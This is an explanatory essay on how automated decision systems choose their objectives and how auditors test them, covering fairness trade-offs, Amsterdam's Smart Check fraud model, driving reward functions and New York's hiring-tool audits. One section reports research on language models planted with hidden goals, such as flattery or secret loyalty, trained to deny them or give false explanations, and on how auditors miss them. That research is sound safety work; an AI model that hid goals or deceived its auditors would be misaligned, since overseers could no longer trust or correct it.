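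Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of positives. Even satisfying them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges and caseworkers.

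Amsterdam's chosen measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, doesn't avoid the problem. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group, an applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged if she was not Dutch and a 26 per cent chance if she was. The chances differ because only 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, a smaller share than among Dutch applicants.

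The theorems show that the measures cannot all be equal if *p* differs between the groups. Lighthouse Reports goes further than this when it writes that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. A perfect model would have eliminated the errors for both groups and also narrowed the gap in the share flagged from 18 points to 13. The values of *p* also depend on the accuracy of the label. If investigators were too ready to call foreigners' applications suspicious, the true difference between the groups was smaller than 47 against 60 per cent, and the conflict between the measures was smaller too.

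Equal rates can also do harm. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with diabetes screening in the United States, where earlier research suggests that a test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. In the paper's data, 93 per cent of Asian patients and 76 per cent of white patients are above that threshold. To screen 85 per cent of each group, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk of only 1 per cent and turn away Asian patients with a risk of 2 per cent, which would leave some people in both groups worse off.

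The argument is strong for diabetes because patients want a test that will help them, and doctors can test everyone who would benefit. It is weaker for fraud checks because the applicant bears most of the burden of a needless investigation and the city gets most of the benefit. Applicants therefore have more reason to care how the city spreads the burden.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

Designers usually write an objective with particular situations in mind, and it may give bad results in others. Research on automated driving shows how easily an objective can fail in this way, even when everyone agrees about the basic goal. Many experimental systems learn to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and training favours those that earn the most reward. The designer writes a reward function, which might give points for progress and deduct them for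 a crash. The total reward for a whole drive serves as a utility function.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what such functions imply. They compared three outcomes: staying parked, reaching the destination, and crashing halfway. Let *G* be the total reward for each outcome, and *q* the chance of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

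*G*(parked) = *q* × *G*(arrival) + (1 − *q*) × *G*(crash).

For example, suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points if it succeeds and −900 if it ends in a crash, and staying parked earns 0. Then *q* is 0.9, so the designer has in effect accepted one crash for every nine successful trips. If the crash happens halfway through a trip, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. To tolerate only one crash every million kilometres, the designer would have to deduct about 10 million points for a crash. A penalty of 900 looks severe beside a reward of 100, and few people would guess that it needs to be so much larger.

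The researchers could do this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher total to crashing halfway than to staying parked. A car could meet even the strictest function's standard while crashing 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate. These functions come from research papers, not from cars on the road, and one was for a racing game. Still, specialists designed them, and nobody disputes that a car should avoid crashing.

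Small penalties for crashing have a practical purpose, because a program that has just started learning to drive crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

They propose eight checks, including whether the reward function omits something that matters and whether it rewards a method instead of a result. At least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded a method, for instance by rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Staying in the centre is usually good driving, but rewarding it discourages a car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.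 This can correct the function for the situations the team tested, but its effect in other situations remains unknown.

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker should do, and for what pay, in every circumstance. Real contracts never do, because the parties cannot think of everything, writing more clauses takes time, and a court cannot verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose and expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, and conclude that misspecification is mostly unavoidable rather than a result of poor work.

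Contracts are incomplete, but they work fairly well because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it she would have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over if that is the quickest route. A rule against breaking things would not be enough, since people might rightly ignore the vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies.

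Contract theory also suggests, counterintuitively, that it can be better not to reward something that is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test results, they may neglect the creative problem-solving that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. Similarly, designers of a driving system might reward speed less than they otherwise would, because they cannot reliably reward courtesy to other drivers.

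The comparison is better at explaining why objectives have gaps than how to fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way to draw on the norms that guide the worker, but they present this as a research programme. Smart Check's 15 inputs gave it no way to draw on such norms, so only the staff who handled a case could notice when its score was unreasonable.

One technical response is to treat the written objective only as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the robot only on dirt and grass, and her reward function does not include lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the function literally, it treats the lava as harmless and drives through it.

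The proposed method asks which true objectives could have led the designer to write this function. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × *V*),

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. Since there was no lava in the tests, a designer who hated lava and one who did not care about it could have written the same function. The method therefore treats the value of lava as unknown.

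The robot also has to be cautious. Suppose it loses 5 points for travelling through the lava and 9 for going around, and that the lava itself might be worth −100, 0 or +100 points, all equally likely. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that planned by averages would still cross it. A robot that gives most weight to the worst case compares −105 with −9 and goes around.

In simulated grids with unexpected lava, this approach did substantially better than following the written reward literally. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) improved on it in *Active Inverse Reward Design* by asking the designer to compare several reward functions, choosing questions that would reveal as much as possible about what she wanted. Both methods need a safe fallback, such as going around the lava. A benefit office could create a similar fallback by sending unusual applications to a caseworker instead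 of scoring them. But both methods also assume that there is one true objective for the program to infer, and there wasn't one in Amsterdam.

### People who disagree about values

The Participation Council's main objection to the city's use of Smart Check was that it was wrong to profile every applicant when so few were dishonest. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Making the fraud model more accurate would not have addressed either objection.

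People also disagree when they accept the aim and know the consequences. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how an imaginary city should share out free rides to court. People who miss a hearing can go to jail. Black residents of this city live further from the court on average, so their rides cost more. With a fixed budget, the city could choose among options such as these:

| Share of rides for Black residents | People who avoid jail |
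|---|---|
| 30% | 730 |
| 50% | 710 |
| 70% | 620 |

19 per cent of respondents chose the option that kept the most people out of jail. The most common choice was an equal split of the rides, and many wanted Black residents to get more than half. This was a small online survey about an invented city, so it is weak evidence of what any real community wants. But the respondents could see exactly what each option would achieve, so better predictions would not have made them agree.

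A designer also cannot solve the problem by adding up everyone's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield read work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen as showing that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on each person's view of their own well-being. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values count, and any such judgement will conflict with some people's values.

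### Should organisations stop deciding by prediction?

Some researchers conclude that these difficulties count against a whole class of systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Developers generally promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The paper argues, for seven reasons, that these systems cannot deliver all three.

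A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, if a student is likely to leave university because she is moving to another city, extra tuition will not keep her. The target variable may not match the goal, and the people in the training data may differ from those the system later scores. Many events in people's lives are hard for anyone to predict. Technical changes alone cannot resolve differences in error rates between groups. A proper appeals process costs much of the money that automation was meant to save. People also change their behaviour to suit the measure, as Goodhart's law suggests.

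Wang and colleagues found 47 examples of such systems and studied eight that were in use and had serious consequences, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and child protection. They found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in each of the eight. Outside this group, the health technology company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested the tool in 2021 measured 0.63.

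The paper concludes that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. At present, journalists and campaigners usually have to prove that a system does harm. The presumption would be weaker where little is at stake or where people can easily go elsewhere. For example, a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday has much less to justify than a court predicting who will commit a crime.

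The evidence for the seven problems in the eight systems is uneven. Many entries rest on partial evidence, such as studies of similar products or the researchers' own reasoning, partly because companies publish so little. Smart Check fits the definition only loosely, since its label recorded investigators' judgements rather than a future event. But it had several of the same problems, particularly the vague target and the mismatch between the training data and real applicants.

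The alternatives to algorithms are flawed too. Wang and colleagues cite Johnson and Zhang, who argue that officials who write rules by hand often use crude categories, such as being above or below an income limit, and never test whether the rules work. Human judgement is inconsistent and can be biased. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own figures, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

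Wang and colleagues accept part of this reply. They agree that a system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm, and that handwritten rules can favour well-organised groups. But they point out that officials could test handwritten rules, and that a simple points formula is often about as accurate as machine learning. They also suggest partial lotteries, in which an organisation chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery suits university places better than bail, where equal treatment matters more.

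Developers should have to show that a system is better than what it would replace, but not that it is free of all seven problems, because no existing procedure is. Amsterdam could make this comparison only because it had evaluated its caseworkers. In the pilot, Smart Check was no more effective than the caseworkers and no less biased, so stopping it was defensible even though the old process was unfair.

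Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose instead keeping the prediction separate from the value judgement. Analysts would first estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can and check that the estimates are calibrated for every group. Policymakers would then look at what different uses of the estimates would achieve, as in the survey about rides to court, ask the people concerned, and choose. That way, someone with the authority to make the trade-off would make it explicitly, rather than leaving it hidden in the training data.

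The separation is never complete, because choosing what to predict and deciding whether the model may use race or sex to improve its accuracy are both value judgements. It works best when the label is close to a fact, such as the result of a blood test that everyone in the data took. But the label "investigation worthy" includes a value judgement, because a caseworker who applies it has already decided how much suspicion justifies a visit to someone's home. To follow the proposal, Amsterdam would have had to check a random sample of applications and record the size and cause of each error. Its council could then have debated how many needless investigations it would accept to find one serious error.

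## Can an audit discover what a system is optimising, and whether it is the right thing?

To judge whether a system has the right objective, an auditor first has to find out what the objective is. The researchers who studied the health-cost algorithm could skip this step because they already knew that the label was cost. An auditor who sees only a system's decisions has to infer the objective from them, which requires some outside knowledge of the people who built and run the system.

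### Why decisions do not reveal an objective

Suppose an auditor has watched the benefit office long enough to predict every decision it makes. She knows it checks everyone who has recently moved. The managers may believe that movers' applications contain more overpayments. They may want to discourage people from moving into the district. Or they may care only about paying people on time and have set up the software badly. The decisions would look the same in each case.

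Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the basic difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A function that gives zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision, just as doubling *B* and *C* leaves a cut-off unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing the same decision maker in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity if the decision maker's choices vary at random in a known way.

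But methods like these assume that decision makers are good at getting what they want, or at least that they err in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a decision maker as a pair, consisting of a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p* that turns rewards into behaviour π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two. The office's habit of checking movers fits all of these pairs:

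| What the office values | How it acts on its values |
|---|---|
| Checking movers | Does what it values most |
| Leaving movers alone | Does what it values least |
| Nothing | Checks movers regardless |

Watching for longer cannot distinguish these pairs, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. The last two seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they cannot be ruled out by preferring simpler theories, as scientists normally do. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. For each pair in the table, that program is hardly longer than one that describes the behaviour alone, whereas a realistic account of someone's aims and biases needs a longer program. Reversing a realistic account, so that the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, adds almost nothing to its length. The argument is only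 partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

They conclude that anyone inferring values needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree.

An algorithm is easier to interpret than a person in one respect, because an auditor can read its training code but can't inspect how a person turns goals into decisions. Here the code shows that training minimised squared loss on recorded overpayments. The auditor still has to ask why the managers chose that label and that cut-off, and whether they understood what they were choosing.

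### Reading Amsterdam's cut-off backwards

Smart Check, the welfare model that Amsterdam abandoned, sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Applying the benefit office's formula to that threshold gives *B*/*C*, the value of a correct flag relative to the harm of a wrong one, as 0.44/0.56, or 0.79. This means a wrong flag does 1.27 times as much harm as a correct flag does good, which sounds reasonable for a city that wanted fewer investigations.

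This reading treats 0.56 as a true probability, and it probably wasn't one, because investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training records than among real applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that the share was exactly half in training and 7 per cent among real applicants. The correction is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

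Odds at the cut-off, on the training data: 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27

Odds for an average applicant, in training: 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

Odds for an average applicant, in reality: 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075

Corrected odds at the cut-off: 1.27 × 0.075 / 1 = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of about 9 per cent. *B*/*C* is now 1/0.096, so one correct flag is worth about ten wrong ones. The result depends heavily on the true share of applications that deserve investigation:

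| True share | Wrong flags that one correct flag is worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 3.1 |
| 7% | 10.4 |
| 3% | 25.4 |

These figures do not estimate what Amsterdam wanted. The 7 per cent is Lighthouse Reports' figure for the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, and nobody measured how many deserved a flag. The calculation also assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training data, and that applications worth investigating looked the same in the old records as among new applicants, differing only in how common they were. It further assumes that someone chose the 0.56 cut-off by weighing the two kinds of error. If the city set it to suit the number of investigators it had, the ratio reflects the city's capacity to investigate.

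An auditor who knew only the cut-off could not tell whether the city was willing to accept ten needless investigations for one good one or had misread its own scores. Misreading is far more likely, because the goal stated in the project's documents was fewer investigations. To rely on those documents, the auditor has to assume that officials meant what they wrote, which is a fairly safe normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

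### Inferring values from who gets what

An auditor can learn more about what a system is optimising if she knows how much each person gains from a decision. Suppose a cash programme would raise family A's monthly consumption by 30 pesos and family B's by 10. If officials give the two families equal priority, they are treating a peso for B as worth three for A.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, extend this reasoning to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month. A poverty score ranked households within each village. The researchers assume that the ranking reflects the value of helping each household, which they write as

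*w* × (*b*₁Δ₁ + *b*₂Δ₂ + *b*₃Δ₃ + *a*).

The Δs are the programme's effects on the household's consumption, its children's sick days and the school days they miss. The *b*s are the values placed on those effects, *a* is the value of giving the money regardless of its effects, and *w* is the weight given to that type of household.

They could estimate the effects because the government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start the programme in 1998 and left the rest until 2000. They then looked for the values that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households. The table gives the results in log points, which are close to percentages for small numbers.

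| Household | Priority in the ranking | Implied weight *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +60.6 | −17.4 |
| Income 10 per cent higher | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| One more member | +11.6 | +10.4 |
| Head finished middle school | −100.7 | −72.7 |

PROGRESA ranked indigenous households higher than others, but an official who valued everyone equally would have ranked them higher still, because they gained much more from the money. The implied weight on them is therefore slightly below average. This result is not certain, since the weight is above average if the researchers value every extra peso equally instead of valuing it more when it goes to the poor. In both versions the weight is much smaller than the ranking alone suggests.

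About 55 per cent of the programme's implied value to a household came from receiving the money at all, 45 per cent from higher consumption and less than 1 per cent from the effects on health and schooling, although policy documents had stressed both. Families choose how to spend the money, so the method detects only where the policy gives a result more or less weight than the families do. The small share for health and schooling therefore does not show that officials were indifferent to children's health.

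The method also needs household characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but not how much officials care about it. Björkegren and colleagues use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without an assumption like this, an analyst could explain any ranking by saying that officials liked the people at the top. If officials cared about something the survey didn't measure, such as a kind of need, the method may attribute their concern to the wrong characteristic. Officials may also have misjudged who would benefit, in which case the values the method infers are not the ones they held.

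Björkegren and colleagues accept this last point and suggest using the results as a "value audit", in which officials see what their policy implies and can change it. In 2023 they also asked 429 Mexican residents how such a programme should set priorities. The residents weighted different households broadly as the policy did, but put more value on children's health.

Few organisations that use decision algorithms have evidence from an experiment. A hospital could run one by randomly offering places in its care programme to patients who score close to the cut-off. The evidence is harder to get for a fraud model, because someone would have to measure how much a needless investigation harms the person investigated.

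### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the objective. With language models, developers also worry about objectives that the model's answers do not reveal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a pre-release search for hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies in the company's Claude Opus 4 model. To test how well such searches work, researchers plant a secret in a model and see whether an auditor can find it.

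In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test whether an auditor could discover hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. The auditor was another language model, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

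| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's side of the chat | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's parameters, though many commercial products would not allow their use. Each uses a helper model to write the prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that examine or alter the model's internal activity improved results on some of the easier targets, from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but not on the harder ones. Even when a tool produced useful evidence, the auditor often failed to use it, could not separate it from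 noise or drew no conclusion from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, likewise reports that current internal tools bring automated auditors no clear gains.

Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned its secret. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, but its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no secret.

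Another experiment is closer to a fraud model or a loan score. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled facts, such as whether to buy a car given its year, colour and horsepower. Each model followed a randomly generated rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, others learned to give a false explanation citing facts the rule ignored, and others gave no explanation. The auditor, again a language model, saw ten decisions and had to predict the other 90.

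When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while more elaborate internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of those tools mostly reflected which facts the model had been given, whether or not those facts affected the decision.

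Both experiments provide only limited evidence about narrow systems. An auditor of a fraud model can usually submit far more than ten cases, and can change one fact at a time instead of relying on a random selection. Success in the second experiment also means finding the rule, not the objective. An auditor who learns that a model flags people who have moved still does not know what the office hopes to achieve by flagging them. Most importantly, the harmful objectives in earlier sections were not hidden inside a model, since the hospital algorithm's makers, for example, knew that it predicted cost.

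The experiments matter most when a narrow tool runs on a general-purpose language model. An employer who uses such a tool to rank CVs cannot read its training code, and its developer may have given it preferences, deliberately or not, that the employer doesn't know about. Asking the tool to explain its rankings is not a reliable check. The evidence so far suggests that an auditor would do better to test the tool on a wide variety of job applications before looking inside the model.

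### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Once an auditor knows what a model is supposed to predict, she can test whether it predicts something else better. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a formal version of this test. Discriminant validity is the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to capture things it shouldn't. A depression questionnaire lacks it if the answers identify anxious people just as well.

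The true target, *Y*\*, is usually unobservable, so the auditor names one or more permissible proxies for it, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ, and an impermissible one, *Ỹ*. For a law school these might be good grades and passing the bar exam on one side, and race on the other. The model passes if its expected loss is higher for the impermissible outcome than for every permissible one:

E[*L*(*Ỹ*)] > E[*L*(*Y*ⱼ)] for all *j*.

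The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as it predicts one of the other outcomes, so the model passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. A pass is evidence against that particular fault, but a failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

The auditor first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, using data she has set aside. This turns a score for academic promise into the best available estimate of, say, the chance that an applicant is white. Next she calculates each person's loss on every outcome. If there is only one permissible outcome, she tests whether the losses on the impermissible one tend to be larger. If there are several, she ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted and averages the rank of the impermissible one. She then shuffles the outcomes within each person many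 times to see how often chance would produce an average that high. If she tests several models or several impermissible outcomes, she needs stronger evidence from each test.

Coston tried this on American law school data, with a model that predicts from test scores and college grades whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 46 per cent of people, but failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91 per cent. Its AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict. A version trained to hide race in its internal representation also failed.

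The AUC is good reason for concern, but the failed test adds little evidence because 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. After recalibration, a score that carried no information about race would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white, so the squared loss for a white applicant would be only 0.07² = 0.005. No model can predict above-median grades with such confidence. Race would therefore rank first or second out of four for the white applicants and fourth at worst for the others. Its average rank could be no higher than 0.93 × 2 + 0.07 × 4 = 2.14, below the 2.5 expected by chance, so the score would fail the test despite revealing nothing about race. Recalibration is supposed to remove the effect of how common each outcome is, but it removes only part of it.

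The same problem affects one of Coston's two tests of COMPAS. She tested whether its scores predict rearrest within two years better than they predict that a defendant is under 25, and they failed decisively. But only a third of the highest-scoring tenth of defendants were under 25, so young defendants must have been a fairly small minority, which makes it easier to predict age with low loss. In the other test, with race as the impermissible outcome, the scores narrowly failed to predict rearrest significantly better than they predicted whether a defendant is Black. The *p*-value was 0.0255 and the limit was 0.025.

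An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that are equally common. For the hospital algorithm, the permissible outcome could be belonging to the 3 per cent of patients with the most chronic conditions, and the impermissible one belonging to the 3 per cent with the highest bills. A score trained on cost would probably predict the impermissible outcome better, and the auditor could then tell that the label was wrong without comparing racial groups.

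Coston says explicitly that passing is not enough, because a model could predict rearrest much better than race and still be a poor guide to crime. Her COMPAS data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the scores to help decide who stays there.

A failed test or a gap between groups does not identify the cause either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers assumed those scores were correct and trained a model to predict them from the text of the applications. They then used a language model to change the signs of gender in each application. The scoring model gave the female versions about 0.6 points more on average, which biased labels could not explain under that assumption. The likely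 reason is that the numerical summary of the text given to the model had lost some relevant facts that correlate with gender, so the model used gender in their place. A model with fuller information showed almost no bias.

Next the researchers biased the labels on purpose, adding an average of *b* points for men and subtracting the same for women. The advantage that the model gives to the male version of an application should then be about

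−0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91.

With *b* = 1, the gap is 1.2 points. An auditor who found that gap with a paired test could not tell how much of it came from biased labels and how much from missing information. The remedy for biased labels is a new target, while the remedy for missing information is better inputs.

### Comparing targets and keeping a record of them

If several labels are defensible, an auditor can train a model on each and see how much the choice matters. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels et al., 2023) develops this idea by extending predictive multiplicity from models that share a target to models with different targets. It compares only models that respect the organisation's limits, such as a fixed number of places.

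Suppose the benefit office can check 200 applications a month. One model predicts any overpayment and another predicts overpayments above €500, and 120 applications appear on both lists. The office has good grounds for checking those 120. The other 80 on each list are there because of somebody's choice of target, perhaps made without much thought. Obermeyer's team made this kind of comparison when it tried three labels on the hospital data. The comparison shows how much the selection depends on the target and who gains from each option. It cannot show which target is right, and an auditor can only compare recorded targets.

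Auditors would have much less to infer if organisations wrote down what they were optimising and why. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a document for this purpose, the Reward Report, to be written before a system goes into use. It would complement existing documents on a system's data and model. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the proposal for systems that learn from the results of their own actions, though it would suit any system whose staff keep adjusting it in response to feedback. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a Reward Report has six sections. One, on "optimization intent", covers the performance measures and the ways the system might fail. Another covers which outside groups the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them. The designers are supposed to keep assessing the system after release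 and compare the results with their expectations.

Such a report could have settled the question about Amsterdam's cut-off by stating who chose 0.56 and what they thought it meant. Facebook would have had to explain in its report why it counted an emoji reaction as five likes. The weakness is that the organisation writes the report itself and can describe its motives generously. But a written objective gives an auditor something to check. If the office writes that a needless check is as bad as a missed overpayment, but its cut-off implies a ratio of ten to one, the auditor can ask it to explain the difference.

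### Choices that no test can make

Each of these methods needs someone to make a value judgement first. Somebody must declare which outcomes are permissible before Coston's test can be run. Nearly everyone would agree that an admissions model should not predict race, but age in criminal justice is harder. One judge may think youth is a legitimate sign of risk, and another that it is a reason for leniency. Björkegren and colleagues' method requires the policy's designers to say which characteristics may affect how much a household counts.

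*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that even an objective based on an unweighted average, such as accuracy, is in effect a choice about how to distribute value. A benefit office that maximises accuracy, for example, treats a needless investigation of a sick applicant as exactly as important as a missed overpayment of €20.

An auditor can rely less on proxies by measuring what happens to people when an organisation uses the system, as Liu and colleagues recommend. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which using data to advise students raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils may drop out suggested little or no effect. A university that wants more graduates can learn more from a trial like Georgia State's than from any test of its model's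 predictions. But if the quickest way to raise the graduation rate is to steer struggling students into easier courses, the trial's results will still show an improvement, and the university will have to decide whether that is acceptable.

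## Do the audits that laws require examine the objective?

Legally required audits mostly don't examine the objective. New York City requires employers to commission a comparison of selection rates, which an auditor can complete without knowing what the hiring tool predicts. European Union law comes closer by requiring some companies to record what their systems optimise or to assess the harm those systems could do. But it seldom requires anyone outside the company to say whether a different objective would have been better.

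### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to choose among applicants for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official summary from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

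The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. For an invented employer with 1,000 applicants, the results by race might be:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 125 | 25% | 1.00 |
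| Asian | 150 | 36 | 24% | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 150 | 33 | 22% | 0.88 |
| Black | 200 | 36 | 18% | 0.72 |

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a hiring procedure disproportionately excludes one group. This is a rule of thumb, so the 0.72 would not prove illegal discrimination, and a ratio of 0.85 would not rule it out.

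Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so this employer could keep using the tool as long as it published the figures. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own anti-discrimination law.

Many tools score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's. The required ratio doesn't reflect this because it is calculated at the median, not at the employer's cut-off.

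### How a tool with the wrong objective can pass

Suppose a company wants to hire repair technicians. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 40 in each group would do the job well. The company could use any of three tools, each of which shortlists 30 men and 30 women:

| How the tool chooses | Good technicians among the 30 men | Good technicians among the 30 women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
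| Predicts job performance well | 27 | 27 | 1.00 |
| Picks at random | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Rewards polished writing | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |

All three tools get a perfect result because the formula doesn't include any information about who would do the job well. The third tool treats applicants badly when it rejects them for clumsy prose, but the audit shows only that it treats men and women equally.

A wrong objective will sometimes lower the impact ratio for one of the groups the audit covers. The auditor can then see that something may be wrong but not why, and may conclude that the wrong group is disadvantaged. For the health-cost algorithm, white patients would have had an impact ratio of about 0.63, although the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

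### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers during the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software-generated CV score 60 per cent of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40 per cent needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights the two equally doesn't. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has put itself outside the law's scope, or uses no such tool. The paper calls this "null compliance".

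An employer also has reasons not to publish its audit. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, according to *Null Compliance*, while a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing an audit that reports low impact ratios could give a claimant evidence for such a case.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find up to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. But an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

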